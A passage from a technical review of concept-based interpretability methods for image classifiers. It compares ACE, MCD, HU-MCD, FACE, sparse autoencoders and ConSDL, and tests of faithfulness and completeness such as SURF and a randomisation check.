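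The matching task is closer to how people use a dictionary, since they see a region of a photograph and need to know which entry it belongs to.

HU-MCD also did best when Grobrügge and colleagues removed and restored concepts in order of importance, the test in which ACE was near random at restoring. Accuracy fell faster with HU-MCD than with ACE or MCD when they removed concepts, and recovered faster when they restored them. HU-MCD's lead over MCD was smaller for restoring, and at some points the two were about equal. Both methods rank concepts separately for each image, so comparing them is fairer than comparing HU-MCD with ACE.

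HU-MCD's concepts are probably easier to recognise because the procedure again draws on human judgement. No one labels "tyre", but the method divides images into separate things using a model trained on human outlines. It can still find unexpected concepts, such as human hands for the class "tailed frog", presumably because people often hold the frogs they photograph. The dictionary is less likely to include a property that people wouldn't outline, such as a faint texture across the whole image.

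### Training on the model's predictions again

All these factorisations choose vectors by how well they describe activations. *FACE* (faithful automatic concept extraction) tests how this affects the model's predictions. It takes photographs that a ResNet-34 classifies correctly and replaces their activations with versions rebuilt from the dictionary. With CRAFT's dictionary for the class "train", the network classified only 40% of the photographs correctly. For "English springer", a dog breed, the top prediction stayed the same but the class probabilities changed considerably.

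FACE keeps the non-negative factorisation and adds a penalty for changing the predictions:

minimise over U, V ≥ 0: ½‖A − UVᵀ‖² + λ · KL(p ‖ q)

Here p is the list of class probabilities that h computes from the original activations, and q is the list it computes from the rebuilt ones. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is 0 if the two lists are the same and grows as they differ more. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

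FACE returns to Yeh and colleagues' aim of preserving the model's predictions, but avoids two objections to their method. It compares the rebuilt model's predictions with the original model's instead of with the correct labels, and it feeds UVᵀ straight into h, without an extra network that could account for part of the match. However, FACE builds a separate dictionary for each class, so it doesn't show which concepts the classes share.

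The results on ImageNet show how loosely the two kinds of error are related:

| Method | Reconstruction error, ResNet-34 | Divergence, ResNet-34 | Divergence, MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.469 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.400 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.221 |

On ResNet-34, ICE rebuilt the activations most accurately and preserved the predictions least well, and FACE did the opposite. FACE's advantage over CRAFT was small on this network and large on MobileNetV2. The total difference between p and q is at most √(2·KL). For a divergence of 0.22, this limit is about 0.66 out of a possible 2, so even FACE's predictions can differ noticeably from the model's.

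*FACE* has a deletion score of 0.891 on ImageNet with ResNet-34, compared with 0.752 for CRAFT (higher is better). The test removes concepts from the rebuilt activations in order of importance. FACE's higher score is partly a result of its training, because the test uses these rebuilt activations and FACE has learned vectors from which h can recover the right answer.

A larger penalty, λ, isn't always better. On ImageNet, a very small λ already improved the insertion and deletion scores, but when λ rose above about 1,000, the scores dropped sharply and so did the accuracy of the predictions. On CelebA, a dataset of faces for which the model had only four classes, the scores kept improving until λ reached about 100,000.

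FACE's concepts also differ from those of the other methods. For the class "gray hair", CRAFT's top concept showed hair, ICE's showed the forehead and FACE's showed other parts of the face. *FACE* concludes that the model relies on facial features. That is plausible, since older people have both gray hair and wrinkles, but the factorisation alone can't establish it. Changing the hair colour in some of the photographs would be a more direct test. No one has studied whether people find FACE's concepts harder to understand, which *FACE* acknowledges as a limitation.

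### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary from activations of many kinds of input, without dividing them into classes. For an activation vector a, it computes

u = ReLU(Wa + b)

â = Vu + c

ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. The weights u give the amount of each concept, the columns of V are the concept vectors, and â is the rebuilt activation vector. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to bring â close to a while keeping most of the weights in u at zero. Some versions penalise the sum of these weights, and others, called TopK, keep only the K largest.

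The dictionary usually has far more entries than the layer's activation vector has numbers, so even a dictionary of random directions could rebuild any activation vector perfectly. But rebuilding it from a few entries works only if the entries match patterns that recur in the data.

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) puts such a dictionary inside an image classifier. The layers after the autoencoder receive only â, so the predictions depend on the concepts by construction, and there is no separate original model that the explanation could misrepresent. The classifier is a B-cos network, in which each layer acts as a matrix that depends on the input. Concept contributions from any layer therefore add up to the class score, whereas MCD's do so only near the output. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than three percentage points.

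Because all classes share one dictionary, an analyst can identify concepts that push the model towards two classes at once. In one example, the network classified a basketball photograph as volleyball. Concepts for balls, jerseys, people in sports shirts and limbs contributed to both class scores, while two others contributed to only one each. ACE would have built a separate dictionary for each sport, so an analyst would have had to match shared concepts, such as jerseys, by hand.

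In one study, 38 volunteers rated these concepts as much more interpretable than the network's individual channels. Channels are a weak baseline, since they often respond to several unrelated things. The bigger limitation is that FaCT explains a network built for the purpose, so someone who needs to audit an ordinary classifier already in use would have to replace it.

### Do two training runs find the same concepts?

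Autoencoders trained from different random starting numbers can produce different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 entries on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. The runs shared only 30% of their entries. TopK autoencoders were less consistent than those with a penalty on the weights. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activation space and shouldn't be read as a list of the features the model uses.

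*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls agreement between runs a "bare minimum" requirement. If two runs return different concepts, they can't both have found the true ones.

Entries that change from one training run to the next seem to matter less than those that stay. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 entries each on one layer of GPT-2. They counted an entry as reappearing in another run if that run had a vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most entries reappeared either nearly always or almost never.

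They then removed stable and unstable entries and measured how much the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions worsened. Removing unstable entries did much less damage, even though they removed four times as many to compensate for these entries being active less often. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of the unstable entries and 11% of the stable ones, while stable entries more often stood for phrases or groups of related meanings.

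Gerasimov and colleagues argue that unstable entries are often different descriptions of the same region of activation space. For example, suppose one run returns the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another returns ⅓(2, 2, −1), ⅓(−1, 2, 2) and ⅓(2, −1, 2). Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but the highest cosine similarity between vectors from different sets is ⅔, so no entry would count as found again.

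Their evidence is that the unstable vectors from one run lie close to the subspace spanned by the unstable vectors from another. That subspace has an effective dimension of around 60% of the activation space, and two subspaces that large must overlap a good deal, so the evidence is weaker than it may sound. However, in an artificial model where they knew the true concepts, the autoencoders recovered the right subspace but returned different vectors each time. If the same happens in real models, it supports MCD's choice to treat a subspace as the unit and not to name its individual directions.

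Researchers have tried several ways to make the dictionaries more stable. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) requires every concept vector to be a weighted average of real activations, which stops training from placing vectors where there are no data, as Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond SAEs*. *Archetypal SAE* reports that its dictionary separated a rabbit's ears, face, body and paws more finely than an ordinary autoencoder did. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the entries of several autoencoders and used those that reappeared most often to initialise a new one. After brief training, the new dictionary was more stable and rebuilt the activations about as well as an ordinary one.

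Choi and colleagues trace part of the problem to the way an autoencoder computes its weights. It uses the same quick formula for every input, and the result is often not the best set of weights for the current dictionary. Training then adjusts the concept vectors to fit poor weights. Their method, ConSDL, solves a small optimisation problem for each input instead:

minimise over u ≥ 0: ½‖a − Vu − c‖² + λ · (sum of the weights in u)

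The penalty makes most weights zero but also shrinks the others, so ConSDL recalculates the non-zero weights without it. ConSDL also discourages very similar vectors from being active for the same input.

They tested ConSDL on artificial activations with 768 numbers, made from known concept vectors. A TopK autoencoder recovered 3,072 true vectors almost perfectly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, but failed with 12,288, where the average was 0.18. ConSDL recovered the vectors almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including those in which some concepts were much rarer than others. On real vision and language models, ConSDL's dictionaries were 17.6% more consistent across runs than the average for six kinds of autoencoder, and its weights were 35.9% more consistent.

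In the artificial data, methods that agreed more between runs also came closer to the true vectors (correlation 0.90). This is a reason to take consistency seriously in real models, where the true vectors are unknown. But each artificial concept was a single random direction that appeared independently of the others, so the test left out concepts that tend to occur together, such as jack-o'-lanterns, which nearly always come with darkness. A method can also be consistently wrong. K-means was the most stable of the three methods on ResNet-50, but if a patch contained a tyre and half a logo, it would record only the tyre every time.

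## What tests of faithfulness measure, and what they found

A dictionary can come out the same in every training run and still misrepresent the model, so researchers also need to test its faithfulness. Kumar and Ahuja write such a test in a general form:

faithfulness error = average over inputs x of d(f(x), s(E(x)))

Here f(x) is the model's output and E(x) is its explanation. The surrogate, s, turns the explanation back into a predicted output, and d is the distance between that prediction and the model's output. In a completeness test, part of the surrogate is a learned network. In SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, the surrogate is a fixed linear sum. Deletion tests match this form less closely, because researchers change the input or the activations and observe how the model responds.

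### Deleting and inserting concepts

Researchers have removed concepts in several ways in deletion tests of ACE and later methods. For ACE they covered the concept's pixels in grey, for MCD they filled the removed area to match its surroundings, and for HU-MCD they carried a mask through the network. For CRAFT they set the concept's weight to zero and rebuilt the activations. For CDISCO, which gets its concept vectors from a singular value decomposition of the activations, they set some of the model's weights to zero.

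Kumar and Ahuja object that it is unclear how to delete a concept. The replacement must remove all of that concept without removing any of another, and common choices such as zero don't guarantee this. Grobrügge and colleagues point out that filling in the deleted part can bring back the information the researchers meant to hide. Averaging the output over many realistic replacements would be more accurate but takes far more computation.

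Kumar and Ahuja also object that the altered inputs may be unlike any real data. A network can behave unpredictably on such inputs, so accuracy may drop because the image is strange rather than because the concept was removed. They cite earlier work in which researchers altered a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its reliance on undesirable features.

The tyre and logo vectors from the factorisation example, (2, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1), show both problems. A photograph with a logo and no tyre has the activations (0, 2, 1). If an analyst removes "tyre" by subtracting everything that lies along the tyre vector, the result is

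(0, 2, 1) − 0.2 × (2, 0, 1) = (−0.4, 2, 0.8)

The activations have changed even though there was no tyre to remove. If the layer never outputs negative numbers, no photograph could produce the new activations. CRAFT's procedure avoids this problem because the tyre's weight was already zero. But if every police van in the data has tyres, a van's activations, rebuilt without the tyres, may still not match those of any real photograph.

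Kumar and Ahuja conclude that deletion tests are unreliable and leave them out of their experiments. That conclusion seems too strong. They take their objections from research on pixel-level explanations and don't measure how badly deletion misleads when applied to concepts. Unlike the alternatives, deletion tests can also help when two concepts always appear together, because researchers have to change something to find out which one the model uses.

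### A fixed linear sum

Kumar and Ahuja set three requirements for a surrogate-based test. The surrogate should be simple enough for a person to follow. It should use everything the explanation contains, including the importance scores. The test should measure error across all the classes, since an explanation can be right about the top class and wrong about the rest.

The completeness measure of Yeh and colleagues meets none of these criteria. It adds a learned network, does not use the importance scores, and counts only whether the reconstructed model picks the correct class. ICE's test feeds the rebuilt activations into the rest of the model, so it needs no extra training, but it does not use the importance scores either.

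SURF predicts the score of class i as

ŷᵢ = αᵢ₁sᵢ₁ + αᵢ₂sᵢ₂ + … + αᵢₖsᵢₖ

where sᵢ₁ is the amount of the class's first concept in the image, αᵢ₁ is that concept's importance, and K is the number of concepts per class. If a van photograph has 1 unit of "tyre" with an importance of 3 and 0.5 units of "logo" with an importance of 5, the predicted police-van score is 3 × 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 5.5. If the layer has several positions, the formula also sums over them. Nothing in it needs training.

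Kumar and Ahuja then compare the predicted scores with the model's in two ways, and average each over the test images:

logit error = (1/C) · Σᵢ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|

probability error = ½ · Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|

C is the number of classes, y the class scores (logits), and p the probabilities computed from them. The probability error runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of the predicted probability that would have to move to other classes to match the model's. If the model's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the predicted ones are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the error is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) = 0.2.

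Each measure covers a weakness of the other. The probability error depends mostly on the predicted class, so it can be low even when the scores of the other classes are wrong. The logit error counts every class equally, but its scale differs from model to model, and it can be large even when the predicted probabilities are correct. For example, class scores of (15, 12, 11) give the same probabilities as (5, 2, 1), but the logit error between them is 10.

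### The randomisation check

Nobody knows the true faithfulness of an ordinary explanation, so Kumar and Ahuja built three explanations whose order of faithfulness they knew in advance. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 classes, and worked at the last layer, where each class score is a weighted sum of 2,048 activations.

The perfect explanation has one concept vector for each class, the model's own weight vector for that class scaled to length 1. The vector's importance is its length before scaling. The next explanation keeps these vectors but draws the importances at random, and the last one draws the vectors at random too. A sound test should give the perfect explanation no error and the fully random one the most error.

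The table shows how often each surrogate picked the same class as the model, with the probability error in brackets. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Explanation | Completeness test | ICE's test | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9.0% (0.865) | 100% (0) | 100% (0) |
| Random importances | 9.0% (0.865) | 100% (0) | 97.5% (0.862) |
| Random vectors and importances | 97.6% (0.125) | 3.3% (0.882) | 1.3% (0.883) |

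The completeness test gave the reverse of the expected order. ICE's test detected the random vectors but not the random importances, because it doesn't use importances. SURF gave the expected order, but its perfect result was guaranteed because, with these vectors and importances, its formula is the model's last layer.

SURF's 97.5% in the middle row also shows that a surrogate can agree with the model on the top class and still get the probabilities wrong. The surrogate nearly always picked the right class, but 86% of the probability was on the wrong ones.

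### How far the check counts against completeness

The 9% is probably a failure of training. In Kumar and Ahuja's supplement, the formula for the completeness surrogate and the count of its operations both imply that the network computes each class's score from that class's single number. Even so, a perfect solution exists. Let fᵢ be the model's weight vector for class i and bᵢ its constant. The network receives

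pᵢ = Φ(x)·fᵢ / ‖fᵢ‖

and the correct class score is ‖fᵢ‖pᵢ + bᵢ. If the network outputs pᵢw for some fixed vector w, the model's last layer turns this into (fᵢ·w)pᵢ + bᵢ. This is correct for every class if fᵢ·w = ‖fᵢ‖ for all 101 of them. That makes 101 equations with 2,048 unknowns, which have a solution unless the weight vectors are linearly dependent. A two-layer network can easily represent such a function.

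The training didn't find it, possibly because Kumar and Ahuja started with a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred times the usual default for their optimiser. When they trained the network with a different loss, it agreed with the model only about 6% of the time for both the perfect and the fully random explanations, so it seems to have learned very little.

Yeh and colleagues define completeness by the best possible network, so the perfect explanation has a completeness of 1. The 9% is therefore not evidence against the definition, but it shows how far a single training run can fall short of the best possible network.

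The 97.6% for random vectors is a more serious problem. Each random vector gives a random weighted sum of the activations, and a set of these sums preserves most of the differences between images. For m random unit vectors in a space of D dimensions, the squared distance between two images shrinks on average to m/D of its original value. The shrinkage typically varies between pairs of images by a fraction of about √(2/m), or about 14% for 101 vectors. Photographs of vans and squirrels that were far apart in activation space therefore remain relatively far apart when each is represented by 101 random sums, and a network can classify them by learning which region of this new space belongs to which class.

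(This explanation assumes that the network sees all 101 numbers together. If it really saw only one at a time, as the supplement's formula implies, 97.6% would be surprising, because 101 classes must overlap heavily along any single random direction.)

The outputs recovered from the random vectors were still far from the model's own, with a logit error of 168.2, against 3.17 for SURF. The network had learned to give the right class by far the highest score without reproducing the model's scores. Completeness doesn't measure this error because it counts only correct answers.

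Other researchers have found the same effect in concept bottleneck models, networks that must predict from concept scores. According to *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a model that uses random projections instead of concepts approaches the accuracy of an unrestricted classifier as the number of projections grows. Learned concepts did only marginally better than the same number of random ones. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) reports that ordinary bottleneck models also gained accuracy from random concepts on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A tree-shaped model, which limits the concepts available to each decision, reached only 75% accuracy with the same total number of random concepts.

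These results make a high completeness score hard to interpret without a random baseline of the same size. Yeh and colleagues' animal dictionary has 53 concepts for 50 classes, about the same ratio as in the randomisation check. They also trained a dictionary with the regulariser alone, which was much less complete, but it is a weak control because its vectors may have covered fewer distinct directions than random ones would. Using 53 random vectors would be a stricter control.

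The check also left out the original measure's normalisation and its separate scores for each part of the image, and Kumar and Ahuja trained the network on the model's own probabilities instead of the correct labels. These differences could change the exact figures, but they don't remove the reason random vectors do well.

### The benchmark

Kumar and Ahuja used SURF to compare seven automatic methods on the same ResNet-50, with five concepts per class. ACE was not among them. The last row of the table comes from the randomisation check and shows SURF's results for one random vector per class.

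| Method | Logit error | Probability error | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| Completeness-trained, with ConceptSHAP scores | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| Random vectors | 3.17 | 0.883 | 1.3% |

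Even the sparse autoencoder put about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. Four of the methods had a higher logit error than random vectors, and the completeness-trained dictionary had almost exactly the same probability error as random vectors.

The sparse autoencoder did not lead in every test. On a network that predicts facial attributes, MCD reproduced 96.6% of the attributes and the autoencoder 81.9%. On VGG11, an older image classifier, the autoencoder again had the lowest probability error, but the error was still 0.567. The autoencoder also matched the model's top class only 62.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for ICE.

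Kumar and Ahuja offer two explanations for the large errors. The first is that most methods build a separate dictionary for each class, using only images of that class. SURF then uses the police-van dictionary to predict the police-van score of every image, including photographs of squirrels, which the dictionary was never fitted to describe. MCD and HU-MCD also have separate dictionaries, but their concepts are subspaces, which capture more of the activations. The completeness-trained dictionary covers all classes and still did badly, so sharing a dictionary across classes is not enough to prevent large errors.

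The second explanation is that most of the methods don't require the concepts to account for the class scores. The completeness-trained dictionary has to account for accuracy, which is a looser requirement. ICE, MCD and HU-MCD do account for the scores, but only by adding a residual that the explanation never shows users. Kumar and Ahuja set MCD's residual to zero for this reason. If the concepts contribute 6 to a police-van score of 9 and the residual contributes 3, SURF predicts 6. This seems a fair test of what the user sees.

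### What the low ConceptSHAP result means

ConceptSHAP scores were not designed for a linear sum of this kind. Each score is a share of the dictionary's completeness, which is at most about 1, and there is no reason to expect that multiplying it by the amount of a concept in an image will give a class score. The products will tend to be small, and if all the predicted class scores are close to zero, the classes get nearly equal probabilities. That alone would produce a probability error of about 0.88 on this model, however good the concept vectors are.

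Scale can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying all the importances by the same number wouldn't change which class comes first, and the surrogate picked the model's class only 6.3% of the time. The method was also at a disadvantage because Kumar and Ahuja first learned 100 concepts for all the classes and then kept only the five with the highest ConceptSHAP scores for each class. Training had optimized the 100 concepts to predict well together, with a network to combine them, but didn't ensure that five of them would be enough. Kumar and Ahuja also used another group's version of the code, to which they had to add the two-layer network and a correction to the completeness score.

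The 0.882 therefore reflects the vectors, the ConceptSHAP scores and the linear sum together. A simple follow-up would keep the vectors and fit the importances to the model's class scores by regression. If the error stayed high, the problem would lie in the vectors. CRAFT's scores have a similar problem, because a Sobol index is a share of variance and has no sign. The test suits ICE and MCD better. Kůr and colleagues show that at the last layer, ICE's concept contributions plus a constant add up exactly to the class score computed from the rebuilt activations.

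SURF applies only to the last layer of a network, where the model's own computation is already a linear sum. A good score doesn't show how the earlier layers computed the activations, which is most of what the network does. SURF also doesn't measure whether people understand the concepts. The explanation with a perfect SURF score has one concept per class, the class itself. For example, it would be that the network classified a photograph as a police van because the photograph scored highly for "police van", which is completely faithful but doesn't help anyone understand the classification.

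Kumar and Ahuja also varied the number of concepts. ICE, CRAFT, CDISCO and the completeness-trained dictionary improved little or got worse as they gained concepts. MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off, at which point an analyst can reasonably stop adding concepts.

### From reconstruction error to completeness

Many automatic methods train on reconstruction error, and Kumar and Ahuja object that nobody can tell from such an error how far the predictions will be off. Kůr and colleagues' upper limit on the output error answers this in part, and they extend it to completeness. Let v(x) be an image's concept scores and D the decoder that turns them back into activations. They define three errors, each a root-mean-square average over the inputs:

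- **Reconstruction error (RE):** the distance between Φ(x) and D(v(x)), the original and rebuilt activations.
- **Fidelity error (FE):** the distance between f(x) and h(D(v(x))), the model's outputs before and after rebuilding.
- **Completeness error (CE):** the distance between f(x) and q(v(x)), where q is the best possible function for predicting the outputs from the concept scores.

They then prove that

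CE ≤ FE ≤ L × RE

The first inequality holds because decoding the scores and applying h is itself one way to predict the outputs from v(x). The best possible way can't be worse. For the second, h never increases a distance by more than a factor of L, so for every image

‖h(Φ(x)) − h(D(v(x)))‖ ≤ L × ‖Φ(x) − D(v(x))‖

Squaring both sides, averaging over the images and taking the square root gives FE ≤ L × RE.

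If a dictionary rebuilds the activations exactly, its concept scores contain everything needed to reproduce the model's outputs. If it rebuilds them approximately, an analyst who knows L can calculate a limit on the completeness error without training a network, which avoids failures like the 9% result. However, a small completeness error doesn't guarantee that the dictionary rebuilds the activations accurately. Accurate rebuilding also doesn't show that the concepts are meaningful, since a full set of random directions makes all three errors zero.

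A large L makes the guarantee weak. If h has ten layers and each can double a distance, the simplest valid value of L is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. For a reconstruction error of 0.01, the guarantee then limits the output error only to about 10, which is enough to change almost any prediction. Kůr and colleagues measured this limit only at two points where the rest of the network is linear and L is easy to calculate. Even there, the actual errors were well below the limit. At the earlier point, this was partly because errors at different positions in the image cancelled out.

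The error can be large even when the limit on it is valid. With 5 to 50 concepts for ImageNet's thousand classes, the fidelity error for the predicted class's score was about 6, which can change the odds between two classes by a factor of e⁶, or about 400.

The first inequality was much tighter. Kůr and colleagues trained other functions to predict the outputs from the same concept scores, and these reduced the error by at most about 9%. The dictionaries here came with decoders fitted to the activations, which leaves little for a learned function to improve. Random vectors have no such decoder, which is why a learned network did far better than ICE's test on them in the randomisation check.

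The same reasoning connects SURF with completeness. A linear sum is also one way to predict the outputs from the concept scores, so the completeness error can't exceed SURF's if we measure both in the same way. A low SURF error therefore guarantees that the concepts are nearly complete. Concepts with a high SURF error may still be complete, so the dictionary that Yeh and colleagues train can have high completeness and a poor SURF result.

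### Do the tests measure one thing?

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three common tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. The paper studies explanations that score or select individual input features, not concept dictionaries, but its tests are closely related to those above.

In their example, a model has four features and gives a score of 20 when all are present. Removing them one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations each assign an importance to every feature:

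| Importances | Error in predicting the four drops | Score with only the top two features | Drop without the top two features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 7 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 6 | 19 |

The first explanation perfectly predicts the effect of each removal, but it does worst when researchers keep only its top two features, because those two alone give a score of only 1. The second explanation does best on that test, and the third does best when researchers remove the top two features instead. The model behaves normally, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

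Shanklin and colleagues argue that none of these tests is the correct one, because the requirement to be faithful is incomplete. An explanation can be judged accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a list of important features doesn't. The list could mean that the model needs these features, that they are enough for the prediction, or that their importance scores predict what will happen if a feature changes.

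Tests of concept dictionaries have the same ambiguity, since they check different things and an explanation can pass any one of them and fail another. A deletion test checks whether the model depends on the top concepts, and an insertion test checks whether those concepts are enough to produce the model's answer. A completeness test checks whether the concept scores contain the information needed for the answer. SURF checks whether the scores and importances, as shown to the user, add up to the model's output.

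HU-MCD and MCD ranked differently in two comparisons that used different tests. HU-MCD generally scored better in Grobrügge and colleagues' deletion and insertion tests. Under SURF, it is more faithful only when both methods have few concepts, and MCD overtakes it as the number grows. The two comparisons also used different image collections, so the choice of test may not be the only cause of the difference.

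Some disagreements are measurement errors rather than different but defensible claims about faithfulness. The 9% that the completeness test gave the model's own weights was one such error. An analyst has to check that a test measures its target properly before asking whether the target is the right one.

The right target depends on how someone will use the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for explaining loan refusals to applicants. It gives each factor a Shapley value and reports the factors with the highest values. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the 4 equally, 2 each, so a notice with two reasons lists the missed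 payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either unlisted factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed one. If the record of credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

ConceptSHAP divides joint contributions by the same rule. To find out which single change to the photographs would most affect a model's predictions, a developer would learn more from removing the concepts one at a time, even if the removal is imperfect.
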